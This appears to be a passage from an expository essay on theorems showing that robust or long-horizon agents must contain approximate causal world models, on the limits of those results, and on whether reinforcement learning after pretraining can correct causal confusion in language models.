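The full proof applies this idea to every variable. It holds all the other variables fixed and uses the switching points to work out the probabilities of the remaining one. Its direct causes are the fixed variables that change these probabilities when their values change. In this example, changing the weather from sunny to grey would lower the chance of wanting ice cream from 0.8 to 0.1, and changing the clothes would not affect it.

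A real agent makes some mistakes, so its switching point reveals the causal model only approximately. If the stallholder's regret can be as high as 0.02, the switch may come anywhere between q = 0.891 and q = 0.927, so the observer's estimate lies between about 0.44 and 0.46. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the error. Richens and Everitt prove that this relationship holds generally when regret is small, and that very weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make approximately optimal decisions under such shifts. The learned model can also be used for other goals in the same environment, without more data.

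They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so the usual link between symptoms and risks no longer holds. The doctor cannot relearn the link by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To judge the patients well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

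### What the theorem leaves open

The causal model can be recovered from the agent's choices under all the shifts together, but the network need not contain anything like a graph or reason by following arrows. A complete table of good responses to every shift would also satisfy the theorem. An agent that copes with only a few shifts doesn't need the whole model, though Richens and Everitt expect it to have learned part of the model.

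The theorem also does not guarantee that any form of training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, no learner can reliably find the right one. Suppose a model has to infer a disease from its symptoms. The joint frequencies of disease and symptoms can be the same whether the disease causes the symptoms or the reverse, but the model should respond differently in the two cases when something changes the symptoms. The theorem therefore supports the 2022 argument when the data contain only ordinary behaviour. It does not show that text is such data, because text also contains reports of interventions and explicit statements about causes.

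The proof covers almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the spread of the outcomes but never the average that the agent cares about. A larger restriction is that the proof assumes the agent's decision doesn't change the world that determines its reward, which excludes most reinforcement learning. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change that world.

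Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that act over many steps. The environment stays the same, but the goals vary. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n things to achieve in order, possibly with alternatives, such as repairing a machine step by step or else finding an engineer. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation, with

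|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method again uses the agent's preference between two alternatives. For example, one could ask the agent to try an action many times and get either at most k successes or more than k. Its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and the value of k at which its preference switches indicates the action's probability of success.

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have quite accurate knowledge of what its actions do. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened. And if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. An agent that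 only has to sell ice cream today needs to know which suggestion works better, but not how well either one works.

This theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole situation, so it does not cover hidden causes. It also concerns one unchanging environment, whereas the earlier theorem concerned shifts. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that somebody tells the agent about its circumstances. The agent has only its own history, so whatever it learns about the present environment must be in its memory. Lampinen and colleagues' agents were in this position. Training had taught them how to experiment, but they could learn each new causal graph only by remembering the five experiments they had just run.

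### Training by acting after pretraining

The 2022 argument was based on the assumption that developers would train models almost entirely on fixed data, with a little fine-tuning at the end. That is no longer how they build leading language models. After pretraining, they now use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, programming and web research.

Acting in an environment supplies data that a larger corpus would not. For example, advice on technical forums to restart a server might be followed by success in 80% of cases, because experienced people recommend it only when they recognise a fault that restarting cures. Among all slow servers, restarting might help in only 30% of cases. A model trained on the forums would learn the 80% rate. If it then tried restarting servers without being able to recognise the fault, it would find that restarting works 30% of the time. Because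 the model's own inputs determined its choice, Schulte and Poupart's result implies that the rate it observes is the interventional one. The model may also need little practice. A hundred attempts would give a standard error of less than five percentage points, and the model would not have to relearn basic facts about servers.

It is less clear whether such practice overrides what pretraining has built in. One encouraging sign comes from image classifiers that relied on spurious features. Researchers who retrained only the last layer of these networks argue that the networks had already learned the right features but gave them too little weight. If language models are similar, a short period of acting could correct a great deal. One possible consequence, noted in the 2022 argument, is that a model that suddenly lost its confusion might make an abrupt leap in ability.

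The evidence from language models is mixed. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were not affected by mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. This fits the idea that training by acting weakens a model's habit of treating its own output as if a well-informed writer had produced it. But Yang and colleagues' agent picked up its habit of needless web searches during reinforcement learning.

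Practice corrects the server advice because the error there comes from a hidden common cause. As in CoinRun, practice could not reveal that a cue merely coincided with the need to search if the two always appeared together in training. Acting in the open world would provide more variety than any set of prepared tasks, but it is slow, and a confused model could do serious harm before training corrected it. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that keep regret low across a wide range of shifts, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its results on the tasks it is given.
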